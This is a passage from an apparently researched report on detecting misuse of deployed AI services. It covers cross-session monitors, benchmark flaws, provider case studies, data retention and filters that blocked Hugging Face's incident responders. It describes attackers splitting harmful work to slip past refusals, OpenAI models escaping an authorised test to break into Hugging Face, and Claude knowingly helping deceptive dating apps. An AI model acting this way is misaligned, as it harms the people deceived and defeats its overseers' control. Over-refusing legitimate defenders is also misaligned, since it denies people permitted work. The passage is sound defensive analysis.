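Most of the improvement came from linking sessions at all. Magnet caught only five more cases than the simpler memory, a difference that could easily be chance. It did better when the researchers flooded the record with repeated messages, catching 66% of attacks at the highest level of repetition, compared with 43% for the simpler memory. Ordinary harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors.

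Linking sessions also raised the number of false alarms from three to six, although these counts are too small to give a reliable rate. Because Magnet relies on the expert list, it can't detect an attack that nobody has already broken into components. The test covered only two kinds of harm.

Choosing what to keep still matters even when a language model can read the entire record. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that read one session at a time with a judge that read every message from every session. Both judges' true positive rates were about half as high on attacks rewritten to be visible only across sessions as on attacks diluted with other material. The full record fit easily within the amount of text the model could read at once, so missing text doesn't explain the drop for the judge that read everything.

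A third detector gave the same model only the 50 highest-ranked fragments, and it was the only one that kept its true positive rate in both tests. Each test had 54 scenarios and used a single family of models. Azarafrooz, who works for the security company Intrinsec AI, makes no claim about rates on real traffic. Still, the result agrees with Brown and colleagues' finding that a short list of suspicious requests works better than a window of recent ones.

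### Delay and cost

A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each message soon has to process a lot of text. In a conversation of 30 equally long messages, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 30 = 465 messages' worth, more than 15 times as much as a monitor that reads each message once. Pramod and colleagues reduced this rereading by having some monitors score only the agent's messages. They also found that a very small model, with 2 billion parameters, still achieved ranking scores of at least 90% on divided tasks when it read the history. On injection, it scored 81%, compared with 98% for a model with 27 billion parameters.

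Another way to save computation is to update a compact numerical summary after each message instead of rereading the text. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to detect jailbreaks that develop gradually over one conversation. Its monitor took 19 milliseconds per turn and caught 83% of 210 jailbreaks, while none of the nine other filters tested caught more than 61%. The monitor's precision implies a false positive rate of about 3.5% on the 800 harmless conversations.

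The monitor raised its alarm after 4.24 turns on average, in conversations with a median length of seven turns. That is quick for a system that has to wait for a pattern, but the model may already have answered several requests by then. Some of the other filters did worse on the full conversation than on only the last five turns, much as Azarafrooz found with longer records.

These comparisons depend heavily on the test data. Qwen3Guard, one of the nine filters, caught only 36% of the jailbreaks in the DeepContext test. But in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), a smaller version of Qwen3Guard achieved a ranking score of 99.7% on a test set with attacks written by people. The paper's own monitor, trained only on synthetic conversations, scored 91.9%. The attacks and harmless chats in that set came from different collections, so both systems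 may have scored higher because of differences in style unrelated to harm.

Mishra and colleagues found a much worse flaw in CoSafe, an older dataset. Every gradual attack in it has three user messages and every direct attack has one, so a program that only counts messages can tell them apart perfectly. Mishra and colleagues prevented this in their own main benchmark by giving every conversation the same number of turns. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of jailbreak filters, found that one type of gradual jailbreak succeeded more than 10% of the time even against filters that judged whole sessions.

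### What laboratory data leave out

All these benchmarks contain a far higher share of misuse than a real service would. Pramod and colleagues allowed a 10% false positive rate. At that rate, if one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the Gemma monitor that judged the latest action would raise roughly 1,000 false alarms for each real one. They report that with a 2% limit, five of the six combinations of main monitor and threat had no usable threshold. Magnet raised six false alarms in 168 cases, so if one user in 10,000 were harmful, about 1 alarm in 480 would be real.

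The F1 scores reported for Magnet and DeepContext don't show this problem, because F1 depends on the share of test data that is harmful. Pramod and colleagues avoided F1 for that reason. A provider would need to run a monitor on its own ordinary traffic to learn how many people the monitor would flag.

Real users also have mixed purposes. Brown and colleagues simulated users who were either entirely harmless or pursuing a harmful goal among harmless requests. A security consultant might collect every component on one of Magnet's lists during a month of legitimate work, and several people might share an account. Magnet's record never drops a component, so a harmless customer's chance of completing a list can only grow over time, though the published test doesn't show how fast.

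A provider can combine evidence from several requests only if it can tell that they came from the same person, and linking them requires records that some customers don't want it to keep. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, devices and network addresses as links that are harder to change than a username, but they tested only a single user ID. Brown and colleagues argue that opening new accounts requires money and effort and may create patterns that a provider can notice. They think stronger identity or payment checks would make opening accounts more expensive and difficult, though they didn't measure by how much.

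Even a company that links related requests perfectly will miss work done elsewhere. In Brown and colleagues' threat model, the adversary already does the most incriminating part of the project on a private model that nobody monitors. An adversary could also use several commercial providers, each of which would hold only part of the record. Isak and Dressman kept each project within one family of models and expect moving work between families to make attacks more successful. They didn't measure how much worse detection would be if only some of the requests reached the monitor.

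## Reports from deployed AI services

A company that runs a public AI service has no list of which conversations are harmful, unlike researchers who wrote or labelled the conversations in their benchmark. Most evidence about misuse of deployed models comes from cases that somebody noticed, either on the criminals' computers or in the provider's records.

### Chat logs from criminals' machines

AI coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex keep a log of prompts on the user's computer. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, described a large collection of these logs from people who mostly seemed to be using AI for crime. The users had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*.

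Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection, even though most of these users made no sophisticated attempt to get around them.

Models sometimes refused. One wouldn't run an attack program against a live website without written authorisation. Another objected to helping a user build a tool to flood websites with traffic, but only after supplying a basic working version. Another user argued at length with a model that refused, then switched to one without safeguards and quickly got results.

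Users' results depended largely on what they already knew. The person with the flooding tool understood little programming and struggled to fix it once the model began to object. Another user knew a lot about bulk email but left nearly all the programming to the model. The resulting system failed a standard email authentication check throughout the logged period, and Gmail began limiting its messages. Skilled users did far better, and some built systems that could carry out an entire intrusion unattended.

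Talos gives no failure rate for the safeguards, and nobody could calculate one from these logs. A person who gave up after a refusal would leave little evidence, so the collection may make the safeguards look weaker than they are. But it also leaves out criminals who were careful enough not to expose their files, and they may be better at evading the safeguards.

Talos couldn't always determine a user's purpose, even from a long record. One Brazilian user left records of 64 sessions of security testing. Some evidence, including a test copy of a site and a report in a security company's name, pointed to legitimate consultancy. But the user also tried passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that it didn't belong to the target. Talos couldn't establish whether the work was fully authorised.

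### A study of 832 banned accounts

Providers see only the traffic on their own services, but they can see it even when the user makes no mistakes. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and the company's investigators had found the accounts. The researchers chose these accounts from a larger set because the evidence was detailed enough to match each user's activity to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of how attackers operate.

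Most of the users wanted help preparing for an attack. Of the 832 users, 560 used Claude to develop malware, while only 54 used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. They didn't multiply the ratings because someone who had built working malware but had no known victim would then score zero. A high score therefore marks an account that deserves attention, whether or not an attack succeeded.

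The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are turning to riskier uses of AI, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. How accounts were selected may also have contributed, if investigators documented serious cases more fully in the later months.

Technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Talos looked at how well the users' projects worked, whereas the score also counts potential harm, which may explain why the two studies seem to disagree. A novice with a dangerous but badly flawed program could score highly but achieve very little.

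The number of techniques an account used was an equally poor guide to its risk. The highest possible score went to an espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed in November 2025. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more, so a monitor that only counted suspicious actions would not have singled it out. The campaign stood out because its operators had arranged for Claude Code to carry out successive stages of an attack with little human direction.

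### What Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and weapons development. Anthropic says that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

The users worked with Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Only one case involved the stronger Fable or Mythos models, and it was an attempt to copy a model's abilities. Better filters may partly explain why there was only one, but Fable 5 was also available for only about nine weeks of the nine months. Anthropic released it on 9 June, withdrew it three days later because of a US government order, and restored it on 1 July, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* (2026). The report would also omit any misuse of Fable that Anthropic failed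 to detect.

There is some direct evidence that filters pushed users towards weaker models. A researcher in a country that Anthropic doesn't serve spent weeks planning work on bird flu, using only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes this to the biology classifiers on its stronger models, and judged that the weaker ones had mostly given clerical help. Avoiding the classifiers therefore left the researcher with less useful answers. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's model, because they thought the safeguards on those models were weaker. A strict filter at one provider can therefore shift some misuse to another.

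**Dating apps.** A Chinese studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people, and users paid to keep messaging. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companionship app, and Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the payments were visible from inside any exchange. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude recognised the harm in its written reasoning but still produced the reply.

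Better screening of single conversations would have helped only with those few. The advertising, the payment system and the number of personas were stronger evidence. Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted other AI companies whose models the studio was using. It notes that wider checks for account abuse often catch such accounts, because most of them came through networks that resell access to Claude.

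**A platform for virologists.** In May 2026 a biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although similar work can also help develop vaccines. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but the application mentioned a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

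Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to shut down the networks that carried the traffic, but the operator regained access within days. The operator later used more permissive models for biology requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The block was useful as a lead as well as a refusal.

One user in Iran built malware and phishing pages through 16 organisations on free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten direct requests that were plainly malicious, but refused less consistently when the user split the work into smaller sessions. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split work, so the size of the drop is unknown. The user designed the finished pages to cloak their harmful content from visitors without Iranian network addresses, but Anthropic could see the pages while the user was building them.

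Sometimes the same account contains both harmless-looking requests and an explanation of their purpose. A procurement manager in Moscow made routine requests to Claude for price enquiries, supplier searches and tender documents. In briefings for a director, also written with Claude, the manager described the purchases as a way around European trade controls.

Detection can also come too late to prevent the harm. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The finished system ran on the customer's own computers with a different AI model, so banning the consultant ended Claude's help with development but did not stop the system from working.

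### Why ban counts don't measure misuse

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. The total includes people who broke the terms of service or connected from unsupported countries, whatever they were using Claude for, so the increase doesn't mean that misuse grew eightfold.

The number of accounts is also a poor measure of how many people are using them. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for training its own models. A single person in Bangladesh used 29 accounts to produce fake news. Conversely, one account that Anthropic investigated passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers.

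The published total also doesn't show how much misuse a provider misses. A company that reports banning 1,000 harmful accounts may have caught nearly all the harmful accounts on its service or only one in a hundred. If it improves its detectors, the total can rise even while misuse falls.

Appeals give a partial view of the opposite error, banning harmless users. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same six months and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11% of the appeals. Calculating a false positive rate would require the number of harmless accounts on the service. The 11% also isn't the share of all bans that were mistaken, since innocent users are probably more likely to appeal than guilty ones, and some innocent users never appeal.

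Outside tips are a better source of evidence about misses. Anthropic finds cases through its own tools and staff, partners, and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. It learned of two of the nine influence operations in the September report from tips. Investigators who study the Russian mercenary group Wagner alerted Anthropic to propaganda work in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on information about a political campaign in Kenya.

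The two cases from tips aren't enough to estimate the miss rate, because the report doesn't give the number of tips about operations that Anthropic had already found. With that number, a rough estimate would be possible. For example, if outsiders reported 20 operations and Anthropic had already found 15 of them, it would appear to miss about a quarter of the operations that outsiders notice. That fraction would approximate the overall miss rate only if the operations outsiders notice are no easier for Anthropic to find than the rest.

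### Keeping records long enough to link them

Many of these cases make sense only when someone reads many exchanges together. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from its strongest models for 30 days on every platform that offers them, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The change mainly affected businesses, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that it overrode existing agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing.

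Stolen access keys are one reason to keep records of how each customer normally uses a service, because those records give a monitor a better chance of detecting use by someone else. A request sent with a stolen key arrives under a legitimate customer's name and may look ordinary. One activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, and mixed the traffic with that of the keys' owners.

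According to Anthropic, businesses generally accepted this reasoning, but many still found data retention difficult. A company that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its own customers and rewrite contracts. Rules limit who may read some information, such as confidential legal advice. These companies wanted their own trained staff to review anything the monitor flagged.

OpenAI responded to the same concerns on 19 August. Until then, its safety systems for customers with zero data retention had judged each interaction separately. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across related interactions without letting the company's staff read them. OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to begin rolling it out in September. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system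 as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the proposal with Anthropic's rule.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in September, after consulting more than 100 customers. Eight members of a financial-sector security group helped define the requirements, including "who holds the data, who holds the keys", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The system analyses a moving window of traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen keys. Customers can separately choose to store the data themselves, to hold the encryption keys, and to have only automated systems review the data for Anthropic.

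| | Anthropic's standard retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic or its cloud partners | The customer, in its own cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI with keys that only the customer holds |
| What checks them first | Automated systems | Automated systems | Automated systems |
| Who receives the alarms | Anthropic | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI sees only the category and severity |
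| Who can read a flagged conversation | Anthropic, in a safety investigation | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, and OpenAI if the customer shares it |

OpenAI was still developing the version in which it stores the encrypted data. A legal exception also covers images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under zero retention.

Anthropic's new system wasn't ready at the time of the announcement, so the company offered eligible customers temporary zero retention on its Fable models. Its *Covered Models* page, which includes models added in November 2026, still describes the system as rolling out in phases. Filters still check each request from customers with zero retention, but Anthropic has no past conversations to link, so these customers temporarily have privacy without full monitoring.

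### What the new monitoring may miss

Sending alarms to the customer works well when the customer is a victim. A bank wants to know that someone has stolen its key or that an employee is misusing its account, and its staff can check the details faster than Anthropic could. But if the customer is running the harmful operation, an alarm would mainly tell it what to change. The platform for virologists, for example, used a zero-retention service to hide the content of its requests, and after the ban its users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

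OpenAI's design handles this better because the company receives a signal it can act on. However, its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm is correct. To challenge an enforcement decision, a customer may have to share some of the content the system was designed to keep private. Frequent false alarms would therefore weaken the privacy promise as well as disrupt the service.

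It is less clear how either system would follow a project spread across several customers. Anthropic introduced retention partly to link activity across accounts, but under the new design each customer can keep its records in separate storage under separate keys. The systems could compare limited signals instead of full conversations, though this might lose the details that connect the parts of a project. Neither company's announcement explains how such a comparison would work.

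Thirty days may also be short for weak evidence. Take the earlier invented example, in which harmful accounts show a sign on 10% of days, harmless ones show it on 2%, and one account in 100,000 is harmful. In 30 days a typical harmful account shows the sign three times, which changes the odds by

5³ × (90/98)²⁷ ≈ 12.5.

The probability that the account is harmful is then still about 1 in 8,000. Detection would take less time with stronger signs, and a provider could keep a running score for each account after deleting the text. But a patient user whose conduct is only slightly unusual could easily go undetected for longer than a 30-day record covers.

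Neither announcement gives a true or false positive rate. Laboratory tests suggest that linking requests helps, but those tests contain far more misuse than real traffic does. So although customers have been told fairly clearly who will hold their data, they have almost no evidence of how much misuse the monitoring will catch.

### When filters turn defenders away

In July 2026, filters on several commercial models blocked people responding to a real attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had discovered an AI-driven break-in to its systems. Its security team wanted to use language models to reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

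To do this, the team had to submit large numbers of the attacker's actual commands. The providers' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't tell "an incident responder from an attacker", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The requests had gone to Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen credentials in the log never left the company.

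Here the input looked harmful but its purpose was to repair the damage, which is the reverse of the usual problem. A filter that let such logs through would also help an attacker who submitted the same commands and claimed to be investigating them.

Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model attracted even more attention than the attack. Cisco Talos calls the time defenders lose to refusals a "safety penalty" and says that it delayed the response in this case. Hugging Face doesn't say how long the delay was, and it had detected the intrusion before the refusals began. It adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

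The attacker turned out to be a group of OpenAI's own models. They had escaped from an authorised test in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed their safeguards. The case shows that a filter can block defenders while the attacking system runs without one. The same would happen if a criminal used a downloaded model, but this case isn't an example of a criminal getting past the filter that stopped the defenders.

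One incident can't show how often defenders meet such refusals. In Google's tests, described earlier, its filters wrongly flagged suspicious-looking security questions far more often than ordinary coding requests, so the problem probably extends beyond this case. Talos advises security teams to measure how often models refuse their work and to have another model available. Hugging Face recommends preparing a capable private model before an incident. A small organisation may then have to pay for hardware and skills it seldom needs.

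### Checking who is asking

Providers can avoid some of these refusals by learning more about the user. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program for people who do defensive security work. Claude Opus 4.7's filters block requests that suggest high-risk cyber activity, but organisations with a legitimate need can apply to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta*. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic now routes the riskier kinds of work that both attackers and defenders do through this programme. Access to the company's Mythos models is more tightly restricted, to approved partners.

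Verification helps because it adds evidence that the request doesn't contain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people send the same request and 20 of them are attackers. A check that admits 80% of the legitimate users and 5% of the attackers would let through 784 legitimate users and one attacker. The share of attackers would fall from 1 in 50 among all senders to 1 in 785 among those admitted. The check would also turn away 196 legitimate users.

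Anthropic similarly concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in technical work on toxins and venoms. Two of the researchers in its September report designed or catalogued these substances, mostly for stated medical purposes. The classifier let nearly all of this work through because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. Anthropic also concluded that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users.

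But a user's identity is easier to check than their purpose. The scientists in the biology cases were real researchers, some backed by respectable institutions, and checking their names and employers might have raised no concern. It was harder to judge whether their projects were safe. A verified security consultant can also go beyond what a client has authorised, as may have happened in the Brazilian case, judging by the user's logs.

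Anthropic can require a more basic check, proof of identity, when it sees signs that a user is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail. This should make banned accounts harder to replace, but it is less effective against someone who steals a verified customer's key. The September report also describes criminals who defeated identity checks at other online services.

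Trusted access also makes the organisations that have it more attractive targets. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't yet released. All of them failed, but the group stole working keys for other models from an AI vendor. A provider that gives security companies fewer restrictions therefore has to monitor their accounts for theft, but those with the strongest case for access may also be the most reluctant to have their work monitored, because they have good reasons to keep it private.
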